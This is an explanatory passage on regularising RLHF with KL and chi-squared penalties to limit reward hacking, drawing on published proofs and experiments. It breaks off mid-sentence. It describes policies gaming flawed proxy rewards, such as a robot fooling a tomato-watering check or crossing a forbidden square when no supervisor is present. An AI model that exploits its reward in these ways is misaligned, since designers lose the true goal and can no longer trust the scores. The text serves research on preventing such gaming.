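Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence for a language model, because it is a sum over far too many possible responses. Training programs therefore estimate it from the log-ratios of responses sampled from the current model, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes.

RLHF usually includes the estimate in the reward. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model scored only complete summaries, but *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that standard implementations apply the penalty at each token. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training on automatic checks, instead adds the estimate to the loss, which is the quantity that the software differentiates and minimises.

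Whether the penalty is placed in the loss or the reward matters because differentiating an estimate of the penalty doesn't always give a correct estimate of the penalty's derivative. When the penalty is in the loss, the software treats the sampled responses as fixed and ignores how changing the model changes which responses it samples. For the plain log-ratio, the remaining derivative is zero on average, so the penalty adds noise without holding the model near the reference. Shah and colleagues tested both placements by training two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on maths problems. With the log-ratio in the loss, training became unstable at several penalty strengths. With the log-ratio in the reward, where the derivative is correct on average, training was stable and the models did better on both maths and unrelated science questions.

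GRPO uses a different estimate for each token, ρ/π − 1 − ln(ρ/π), which has the same average as the log-ratio but varies less. Shah and colleagues found that training with this estimate in the loss was stable, although its derivative is biased. For a single token, its average derivative is that of KL(ρ‖π), which swaps the two policies. The swapped divergence mainly penalises a model for abandoning outputs that are common in the reference. In the earlier example of a model that gives a nonsense answer half the time, making the nonsense ten times rarer in the reference raises KL(π‖ρ) from 1.6 to 2.8, but the swapped divergence only from 0.64 to 0.69. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), an estimate based on the squared log-ratio gives the right derivative for each token on average, as long as the samples come from the current model.

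The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. Stiennon and colleagues used a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries, while Shah and colleagues used the initial base model. PPO, the algorithm used in both early OpenAI projects, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its own recent version. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that this slows the drift from the starting model, but the limit moves with the policy. Some developers leave out the reference penalty, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that these developers' models still tend to stay near the starting point because they are rarely trained until they stop changing.

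The values of β used in practice can look small. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles, with rewards scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. One standard deviation of extra reward therefore multiplied a response's odds by e¹⁰, the same factor as for the hack at β = 1. In other runs, they adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near a chosen value, because runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the reference.

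Training may also stop well short of the optimal policy in the formula. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a task with a known reward, an automatic score for positive sentiment. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, their model earned clearly less reward than the optimal policy at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. A short run may therefore not reveal a hack that the objective favours.

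### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) measures the evidence for each response, and π* is the updated belief.

For example, suppose the reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If the reference policy gives two replies equally often, and they have a 90% and a 30% chance of being inoffensive, π* gives them 75% and 25% of the time. Halving β is equivalent to counting the evidence twice, and changes the split to 90% and 10%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same pattern, in which a strong penalty produces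 only a modest update.

This interpretation justifies the penalty even if the reward has no errors. Without a penalty, training favours a model that gives only the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues argue that nobody would want this from a language model, even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because it should produce a range of text. If the designer wants that range, π* is the goal, and the penalty does not bias training away from it.

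The argument assumes that exp(r/β) is a valid measure of evidence, but this fails in reward hacking. In the three-response example, the prior odds are 700 to 1 in favour of the ordinary answer over the hack. At β = 1, the proxy counts as evidence of about 8,100 to 1 in favour of the hack. Correctly updating on this false evidence gives odds of about 12 to 1 in favour of the hack. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy whose errors a language model can exploit, and that their approach so far gives little guidance on choosing settings for training.

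The interpretation also assumes that the reference policy's response frequencies are a sensible prior. In the earlier example of a company choosing projects, the prior described how valuable projects tend to be. Here it describes how often the reference policy gives a response, so an excellent answer that the reference rarely gives starts at the same disadvantage as an equally rare hack.

### The penalty as protection against a worse reward

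Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, begin with the possibility that the reward is wrong. They imagine an opponent who can lower the reward of each response by an amount Δ(y), or raise it by making Δ(y) negative. In the notation used here, the opponent must satisfy

Σ ρ(y)·exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

Large cuts are therefore possible only for responses that the reference rarely gives, and the opponent must balance any cut by raising the reward for other responses. Against a policy π, the most damaging choice is Δ(y) = β·ln(π(y)/ρ(y)), which is what the penalty subtracts. So the policy that maximises the penalised objective also does best against the most damaging change the opponent can make. In the three-response example at β = 1, the opponent cuts the reward for the hack from 10 to 3.26 and raises the other two rewards to the same value,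 so the policy can't gain by shifting from one response to another.

Brekelmans and colleagues derive a guarantee from this. If the true reward is one of the changed rewards available to the opponent, the policy's expected true reward is at least J(π). If the true reward is outside this set, but adding a constant c to the reward of every response would bring it inside, the expected true reward is at least J(π) − c. In the example, this gives the following results.

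| β | Penalised objective J | Smallest constant c | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.07 | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.06 | −0.57 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 3.26 | 8.09 | −4.83 | −3.97 |

The designer can estimate J, which rises as the penalty weakens, but she can't compute c, because it depends on the true reward. To rely on the guarantee, she has to assume that the proxy greatly overrates only very rare responses. An overestimate of size Δ doesn't undermine the guarantee only if the reference produces that response much less often than exp(−Δ/β). The proxy overrates the hack by 15 points, so this limit is about 8% at β = 6 and about 0.06% at β = 2. The reference produces the hack 0.1% of the time, which is far below the first limit but above the second.

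## What can be proved about penalising departure from reference behaviour?

The guarantee from Brekelmans and colleagues depends on how much the proxy overrates each response, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Other guarantees rely on different assumptions, some of which are easier for a designer to check.

### Picking from the best of the reference's behaviour

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which Laidlaw and colleagues mention as an alternative to a penalty. A quantilizer uses the proxy only to rank the actions the reference policy might take. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's behaviour, where the designer chooses q, say 10%. It then picks among them at random, in the same proportions as the reference policy.

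Each option that it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference, and the probability of every other option falls to zero. So π(y) ≤ ρ(y)/q for every option y. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm that a response does. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all options gives

Σ π(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ρ(y)·c(y).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference's. The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the limit holds however badly the proxy misjudges some options. It also holds for costs nobody has thought of.

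In the earlier example with three responses, the reference gives the hack 0.1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 10% gives the hack 1% of the time and the better answer 99% of the time. Its expected true reward is 1.93, compared with 1.29 for the reference and about 1.31 for the best KL penalty. Raising the hack's proxy reward from 10 to a million would not change the quantilizer's behaviour, because the hack already ranks first. Lowering q to 1% makes the quantilizer give the hack 10% of the time and reduces its expected true reward to 1.30, and at q = 0.1% it gives the hack every time.

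To use the guarantee, the designer only needs to know that the reference's expected cost is low. She can estimate this from the reference's record, as long as someone can recognise the cost when it occurs. Rare disasters are harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that the reference causes a disaster less than once in a million runs, she would need about three million runs without one. Even then, a quantilizer with q = 1% could cause a disaster once in every 10,000 runs.

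The factor 1/q also applies only if the quantilizer chooses among whole runs. If it instead picks from the best half of actions at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the reference.

### A floor under the true reward

A quantilizer limits costs but doesn't promise any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem covers improvement too, using the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Let g be the trained policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference. Let G be its gain in true reward, measured the same way. The theorem states that

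G ≥ (1/r) · (g − √(1 − r²) · √χ²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder.

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference.
2. Write the proxy as r times the true reward plus an error. Under the reference, this error has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r².
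3. The trained policy can find a positive average error only by visiting some situations more often than the reference does. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a sum of products can be, caps this average at √(1 − r²) · √χ².
4. The proxy gain g equals r·G plus the average error, so g ≤ r·G + √(1 − r²) · √χ². Rearranging gives the theorem.

Maximising the right-hand side is equivalent to maximising

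J_proxy(π) − λ·√χ², with λ = σ·√(1 − r²),

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. A perfect proxy needs no penalty, and the penalty strength approaches σ as the correlation approaches zero. At λ = σ, no policy scores better than the reference, because the same inequality shows that g can never exceed √χ². Complete caution therefore leaves no room for improvement.

Suppose r = 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 0.5 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 0.5, the true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.707)/0.8, or about 0.095 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 1, the bound is (0.5 − 0.6)/0.8 = −0.125. The true reward may still have risen, but the theorem no longer guarantees an increase.

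The reference has zero gain and zero divergence from itself, so its bound is zero. The highest bound of any policy is therefore at least zero, and the policy that attains it can't earn less true reward than the reference. With the correct r and perfect optimisation, the penalty thus rules out reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

In the three-response example, r is 0.58 and σ is 0.53, so λ is 0.43. The best policy under the penalised objective gives the better answer 96.2% of the time and the hack 3.8% of the time. The theorem guarantees an expected true reward of at least 1.58, and the policy's actual value is 1.74. That value is 0.44 higher than the reference's, whereas the best KL penalty improves on the reference by only 0.02.

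### The worst reward that fits the correlation

A sharper bound is available from the same information. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference, along with a fixed average and standard deviation. Any of these could be the true reward. They look for the policy that does best against the worst of them:

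maximise over π the minimum over R of J_R(π).

They solve the inner minimisation exactly, which gives

G ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

With the numbers used above, the bound is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × √0.25 = 0.10 at a divergence of 0.5. At a divergence of 1, it is 0.4 − 0.6 × √0.75, or about −0.12.

The formula has a geometric explanation. The change from the reference to the trained policy is an arrow of length √χ². Its component along the proxy is g, so by Pythagoras' theorem its perpendicular component is √(χ² − g²). The true reward is another arrow, and r is the cosine of its angle with the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward and the policy change lie on opposite sides of the proxy, so their angles with it add up. Here the true reward makes an angle of 37° with the proxy. At a divergence of 0.5, the policy change makes an angle of 45° with the proxy, so the total is 82° and the true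 reward still rises slightly. At a divergence of 1, that angle grows to 60° and the total to 97°, which is more than 90°, so the true reward can fall.

The same picture shows that the two bounds always have the same sign. Both are positive exactly when g is greater than √(1 − r²) · √χ². Since √χ² is the largest proxy gain possible at a given divergence, a policy must achieve more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum for the bounds to be positive. That fraction is 60% at r = 0.8 and 95% at r = 0.3.

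The worst reward may be one no sensible person would want. Liu and colleagues therefore also study a version in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking in traffic. This rules out many absurd rewards, but the designer has to know the right features.

### Actions and whole runs

Both bounds compare how often the two policies visit each situation over a whole run. The usual RLHF penalty compares only the actions they choose in the situations that come up. Over a long run, small differences in action can lead to very different situations. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases, a controller gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin, so training favours slightly smaller doses. Each dose is close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

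Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on actions can't provide a similar guarantee. For a large family of such penalties, including KL and chi-squared at any strength, they construct an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the true reward.

The construction relies on an irreversible move from a good state to a bad one. Suppose the reference policy makes this move with probability 1% at each step, and the trained policy with probability 2%. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run that starts in the good state spends about half its discounted time there under the reference policy, but only about a third under the trained policy. The KL divergence between their action distributions in the good state is just 0.004. If the probabilities are instead 0.1% and 0.2% and the discount factor is 0.999, the divergence falls to 0.0004, but the time in the good state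 still drops from a half to a third. If the proxy gives the bad state a higher reward, the trained policy can therefore gain more proxy reward than it loses to the penalty on actions. The proxy can still correlate positively with the true reward, because the two agree in other parts of the environment.

The two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a language model gives a single response to a prompt, because the response is the whole run. The KL versions also coincide if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They no longer coincide if a tool or a person replies unpredictably during the run. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two kinds of penalty to diverge as developers trained language models on longer conversations and tool use.

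Occupancy measures are harder to work with because a neural network doesn't output them directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the trained policy's situations and actions from the reference's, and use its output to estimate the ratio between how often each policy produces them. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, so the penalty was too weak in situations the reference rarely reached. They also prove an upper bound on the estimation error, but the part of the bound that depends on sample size shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that part takes sixteen times as much data.

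### How a tiny KL divergence can hide a large error

The proof uses chi-squared divergence because r determines the variance of the proxy's error under the reference. Limiting that variance is enough to control the average error at a given chi-squared divergence, but not at a given KL divergence. KL divergence depends only on the logarithm of each probability ratio, so it can stay small while a few rare responses become far more common.

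Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail when the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of an extreme reward falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the true reward has a light tail, these policies earn almost no more of it than the reference does.

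For example, suppose the proxy reward under the reference policy is always at least 1 and exceeds any higher value x with probability 1/x³. Its average is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. Suppose also that a trained policy behaves like the reference most of the time but produces rewards above some threshold more often. The last column of the table gives the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence if the proxy reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

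| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, reference | Chance of exceeding it, trained policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Gain in average proxy reward | Largest gain with a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10 million | 15 | 0.06 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 1 billion | 15 | 0.007 |

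In every row, the average proxy reward is at least ten times the reference's, because rarer behaviour earns proportionally higher rewards. The KL divergence still shrinks towards zero. If the true reward always lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most 0.0001 in the second row. A designer who looked only at the proxy reward and the KL divergence would think training had been a great success.

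A chi-squared penalty would prevent a policy from gaining a lot of proxy reward while staying close to the reference behaviour, because chi-squared divergence grows rapidly when the policy makes rare outputs much more likely. At a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the average proxy reward can rise by at most 0.1 standard deviations, measured under the reference policy. This holds whatever the shape of the reward's tail, as long as the standard deviation is finite.

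Kwa and colleagues don't prove that training would find these policies. The usual objective has no best policy here, because the sum Z in the formula for π* is infinite at every β. They think training would more likely increase the proxy reward and the divergence together. If the designer adjusts β to hold the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, Kwa and colleagues expect the true reward to end up close to the reference policy's, because once hacks supply most of the proxy reward, making them more extreme improves the objective more than improving ordinary responses does. They support this with an informal model, not a proof.

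KL penalties work much better if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward. The proxy is the true reward V plus an error X, so the factor exp((V + X)/β) in the formula for π* splits into the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect how often the policy achieves each level of true reward. The policy therefore gets as much true reward as it would if the designer had trained it directly on V at the same β. If V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero.

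A designer can partly check whether rewards have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of their reward samples looked roughly normally distributed, but the larger model's rewards for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

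The assumption that errors are independent of the true reward is harder to defend. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the true reward eventually falls as training on a reward model continues, which shouldn't happen with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are larger for bad responses. Like heavy-tailed errors, errors that depend on the true reward can cause problems even if they average zero at every level of true reward. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed, and the proxy has large, normally distributed errors when the true reward is between −1 and 1 but none otherwise. Selecting for very high proxy scores then picks options with a true reward of at most 1, because only those options have errors large enough to reach such scores.

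Quantilizers have similar problems when q is very small. Keeping only options above a proxy threshold is the same as using a quantilizer whose q is the reference's chance of exceeding that threshold. So, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed, with a bounded true reward and independent power-law errors, the expected true reward returns to the reference's average as q shrinks. The expected true reward falls further in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form of Goodhart's law. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², their formula implies that a quantilizer with q = 0.1% achieves only about 0.1% of the reference's average true value.

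In 2024, Huang and colleagues also argued for a chi-squared penalty over a KL one, in work on learning from people's preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this work as mainly theoretical. Huang's algorithm learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the main danger is that the trained policy will favour responses that the comparisons hardly cover. The chi-squared term penalises this heavily.

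### When the bounds guarantee nothing

Neither bound applies if the trained policy does something that the reference never does, because the correlation r describes only the reference's behaviour and gives no information about the true reward elsewhere. Language models usually give every token some probability, however small, so in theory this problem doesn't arise when the reference is a language model. For a model that writes one response at a time, the designer can compute the ratio of any response's probabilities under the trained policy and the reference. For a traffic controller, she has to estimate the ratio, and the estimate is least reliable where the reference has hardly any data.

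A good policy can also lack a guarantee even if it stays within the reference's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

For r = 0.5, the construction amounts to an assistant receiving two kinds of question. On one kind, the reference gives good and bad answers equally often. On the other, only one answer is possible. Good, bad and forced answers each make up a third of the reference's behaviour.

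| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | −1 | 0 |
| Forced | 0 | −1 |

Always giving the good answer where there is a choice would raise the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.41. But the chi-squared divergence would be 0.67, so Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is −0.60. Smaller shifts in the same direction have negative bounds too, so the penalised objective favours the reference. Training on the proxy would be harmless here, since the proxy ranks the good answer above the bad one. A designer who knows only r can't tell this case from one in which the same shift would lower the true reward.

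For every r in the same range, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct an environment where maximising the bound produces the best policy for the true reward. So the correlation alone doesn't determine whether the penalty leaves room for improvement. The designer can find out by training a policy and computing its bound, but only if she knows r.

### Can anyone measure the correlation?

The designer can compute the proxy's standard deviation and the proxy gain, and she can estimate the chi-squared divergence. But r depends on the true reward, which she can't measure. She might ask people to judge a sample of the reference's responses carefully and compare their judgements with the proxy. This gives the proxy's correlation with those judgements, which may share some of its errors.

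Even perfect judges could miss rare hacks. If they assess 1,000 of the reference's responses in the three-response example, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no hack. In that case, the measured correlation r would be exactly 1, because the proxy and the true reward agree on the other two responses, and the formula would set the penalty to zero. Training would then produce a policy that always hacks, with a true reward of −5. Any estimate of r of 0.9 or more would lead to the same policy.

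Learned reward models can be misleading in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a model's average squared error under the reference is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. Suppose the hack occurs once in a million responses. The average squared error is then about 0.1% of the variance, so r is at least 0.998, but a policy trained on this proxy without a penalty would still always hack. In 2024, Fluri and colleagues studied this gap between low training error and high regret (the true reward lost compared with the best policy). With the correct r, which is about 0.9995, the chi-squared penalty would keep the hack to about 0.1% of responses, but rounding r up to 1 would remove the protection entirely.

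Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled method for choosing r. They trained policies with several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case reward. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Because r determines which rewards count as possible, the worst cases for different values of r aren't directly comparable. They point out that Laidlaw and colleagues instead chose the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which is impossible if the true reward is unknown.

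A designer could improve her estimate by checking the responses where the proxy is most likely to be wrong. In the three-response example, she could generate 5,000 responses from the reference, score them with the proxy and have people judge the top 50. There is a 99% chance that at least one of those 50 would be a hack. She could then correct for the selection when estimating r. This takes 50 judgements instead of 1,000, but it works only if the judges can recognise the hack. If the hack occurred once in a million responses, she would have to generate and score several million to have a good chance of finding one.

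## How much reward hacking does a reference penalty prevent, and what performance does it cost?

Researchers can measure a penalty's effect on tasks where they can compute the true reward but keep it out of training. They train some policies on the proxy alone and others on the proxy with a penalty, then score them all on the true reward. A policy that scores below the reference policy has hacked the proxy. A policy trained on the true reward shows roughly how much improvement was possible.

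### Five tasks with a hidden true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues ran this experiment on five tasks, including the traffic merge. In the insulin task, the reference policy imitates a conventional feedback controller, and the true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk. In the pandemic task, the policy sets the level of lockdown in a simulated population based on COVID-19 test results. The proxy reward leaves out the political damage from lockdown decisions, and the reference policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used.

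The fourth task is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. When the robot stands in a sprinkler, it sees every tomato as watered and earns proxy reward for this. The reference policy was trained on the true reward but takes a random action 10% of the time. The fifth task is RLHF on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

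Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and chi-squared penalties, both on actions and on occupancy measures. They tried 7 to 14 strengths of each penalty, with five random seeds per strength. The table shows the median true reward across the five seeds at the best strength.

| Task | No penalty | Reference | KL penalty on actions | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
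| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

For the language model, a penalty on actions is the same as one on occupancy, so the fifth column gives the chi-squared penalty instead.

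Without a penalty, reward hacking occurred in every task, and the penalties prevented nearly all of the damage. Only one penalised score was below the reference (−73.4 for insulin), and the difference is well within the random variation between runs. These results don't show how common hacking is, because Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings to ensure it would occur without a penalty.

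The penalties differ much more in how much improvement they allow. The KL penalty on actions achieved 70% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic, 18% in the tomato grid, and practically none in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The best occupancy penalty achieved 84% in traffic and 86% in the insulin task, but only 21% in the pandemic task. A good pandemic policy is presumably quite unlike any strategy in the reference's mixture, so a penalty for differing from those strategies rules out most of the possible gain.

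In the tomato grid, training with the occupancy penalty did better than training on the true reward, so the latter must not have reached the optimum. The last column is therefore only an estimate of the best possible performance.

Picking the best of four occupancy penalties for each task also inflates the results. In three of the four control tasks, the best was a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together, which the theory recommends. In the pandemic task, it was a KL penalty on situations alone. A designer who always used the recommended penalty would have scored −11.17 in the pandemic task, achieving 11% of the possible improvement.

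### What happens at other strengths

Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty. The next table shows how the same chi-squared penalty performed at the weakest and strongest settings they tried.

| Task | Reference | Weakest | Best | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −59.11 | −1.15 | −1.85 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −27.16 | −11.17 | −12.20 |
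| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −164.0 | −47.6 | −113.3 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 0.53 | 9.17 | 7.99 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.20 | 16.94 | 16.13 |

A penalty that is too weak usually does far more harm than one that is too strong, and the best strength tends to be close to the point where hacking begins. In the pandemic task, halving the best strength lowered the true reward from −11.17 to −27.16. In the traffic task, the median run did not hack at half the best strength, but at least one of the five runs did. At a quarter of the best strength, the median fell to −54.35. The KL penalty on actions was just as sensitive to strength in traffic. It scored −1.33 at its best strength and −45.72 at the next weaker one, which was 40% as strong.

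The insulin task is an exception, since the policy trained with the strongest penalty did much worse than the reference policy. The theorem rules this out for a perfectly trained policy, so the likely causes are imperfect training and errors in the estimated divergence. A strong penalty is therefore not necessarily safe if a neural network has to estimate it.

The theorem's recommended penalty strength is σ·√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference and r is its correlation with the true reward. In the four control tasks, the best strengths were between 2% and 20% of σ. The formula gives 20% when r is about 0.98, and 2% when r is 0.9998. At a more ordinary correlation of 0.8, it gives 60%. A designer who followed the formula would usually choose a much stronger penalty than the one that worked best, and would give up some improvement in exchange for the theorem's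 guarantee.

### A second test of the same penalty

Liu and colleagues ran the occupancy penalty on the same five tasks and compared it with their max-min method, which trains a policy against the worst reward that fits the assumed correlation. They scored the policies on the true reward and on that worst-case reward, which is measured in standard deviations and is always zero for the reference policy.

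| Task | Reference, true reward | Penalty, true reward | Max-min, true reward | Penalty, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

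The penalty earned more true reward than max-min in three tasks and less in two. In the pandemic task it earned less than the reference, so it failed to prevent hacking. The penalty's strength may just have been poorly chosen, because it scored −11.45 in another of Liu and colleagues' runs. Longer training of the network that estimates the divergence raised the penalty's score to −11.06 in the pandemic task and helped slightly with insulin, but lowered the true reward in traffic and the tomato grid.

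Max-min did better on the worst-case reward in every task, often by a large margin. But all the worst-case scores are negative, so every trained policy did worse on this measure than the reference, which scores zero. Max-min therefore fell short of the best possible value of its own objective. Its policies still earned more true reward than the reference in all five tasks, so their true reward was much higher than the worst case the correlation allows.

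The guarantee became more useful when Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. A version of max-min built on this assumption had a worst case of +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic task, as long as the designer knew the right features. When the worst-case reward could also use features missing from the proxy (commute time and political cost), the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee thus failed when the proxy left out part of the goal, which is a common cause of reward hacking.

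Worst cases can be unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of feature weights at each of several correlations and averaged the results for traffic and the pandemic. Max-min had the highest average and the smallest spread over a wide range of correlations. The reference policy had the lowest average at every correlation, which suggests that not training at all also sacrifices performance.

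How well both methods work depends heavily on the assumed correlation, r. Liu and colleagues trained policies in each of the four control tasks for nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, and used the theorem's formula to turn each value into a penalty strength. Max-min beat the reference policy's true reward in 13 of the 36 settings, and the penalty did in 15. In the tomato grid, max-min scored between 6.6 and 8.2 when r was between 0.2 and 0.6, but about 1 or less at every other value.

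The penalty scored below 1 at all nine strengths in the tomato grid. This is hard to reconcile with Laidlaw and colleagues' scores of around 8 at nominally the same strengths. The two groups agree closely on the penalty's best score in that task, about 9.1, so the disagreement is about how sensitive the score is to the penalty's strength.

Liu and colleagues chose their max-min policies mainly by worst-case return, and the chosen policies beat the reference policy in all four control tasks. This is encouraging because a real designer could choose the same way. In the tomato grid, however, six other values of r gave a slightly better worst-case return than the chosen value, and two of those six policies earned almost no true reward. The chosen policy spent the least time in situations the reference policy never visits.

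### When no strength works

So far, some penalty strength has usually allowed at least a small improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether such a strength always exists. In each of four small grid worlds, they trained three policies: a reference policy, trained on a version of the task without the hack and then frozen; a hacking policy, trained on the proxy; and an intended policy, trained on the true reward. They then looked for a penalty strength λ at which the penalised objective ranks the intended policy above the other two.

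Let a be the intended policy's gain in proxy reward over the frozen policy, and h the hacking policy's gain. Let D_a and D_h be their divergences from the frozen policy, and suppose that D_h is larger. The intended policy beats the frozen one only if λ < a/D_a, and beats the hacking one only if λ > (h − a)/(D_h − D_a). Some λ satisfies both conditions exactly when

a/D_a > h/D_h.

A penalty weight λ can suppress the hack and keep the intended improvement only if the intended policy gains more proxy reward per unit of divergence than the hack does. Suppose the intended policy gains 10 in proxy reward at a divergence of 2, and the hack gains 40 at a divergence of 5. Suppressing the hack then requires a λ above 10, but any λ above 5 also suppresses the intended improvement. If the hack gained only 20, any λ between 3.3 and 5 would work.

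Each grid world contains a different hack. In the box-moving task, the agent should push a box upwards, but a tile at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5. In the supervisor task, the shortest route crosses a forbidden square, and the agent is penalized for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The tomato task is similar to the one above, with a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato. In the last task, diamonds are worth 1 point per step and rocks are worth -1, but a switch makes rocks worth 10 under the proxy.

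The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable λ existed. Opryshko and colleagues derived each policy from the learned action values in two ways. The graded version gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities, and the greedy version takes the highest-valued action, except that 5% of its moves are random. The chi-squared columns use the square root of the divergence, as in the theorem.

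| Task | Graded, chi-squared | Graded, KL | Greedy, chi-squared | Greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomatoes | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable penalty strength existed in only 42 of the 160 cases, and a designer would still have had to find it. In the rocks task, no strength worked, probably because the hack yields so much more reward than playing as intended.

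The test is strict because it compares only three fixed policies. Training on the penalised objective could find a fourth that improves on the frozen policy without matching the intended one. Laidlaw and colleagues' success on the tomato task suggests that this can happen, although they used a different grid and reference policy. The results also depend heavily on how the policies choose actions, as the supervisor task shows. Still, the test shows that often no penalty strength selects the policy the designer wants.

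Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that doesn't hold the policy near a reference. It checks each new experience before the agent may learn from it:

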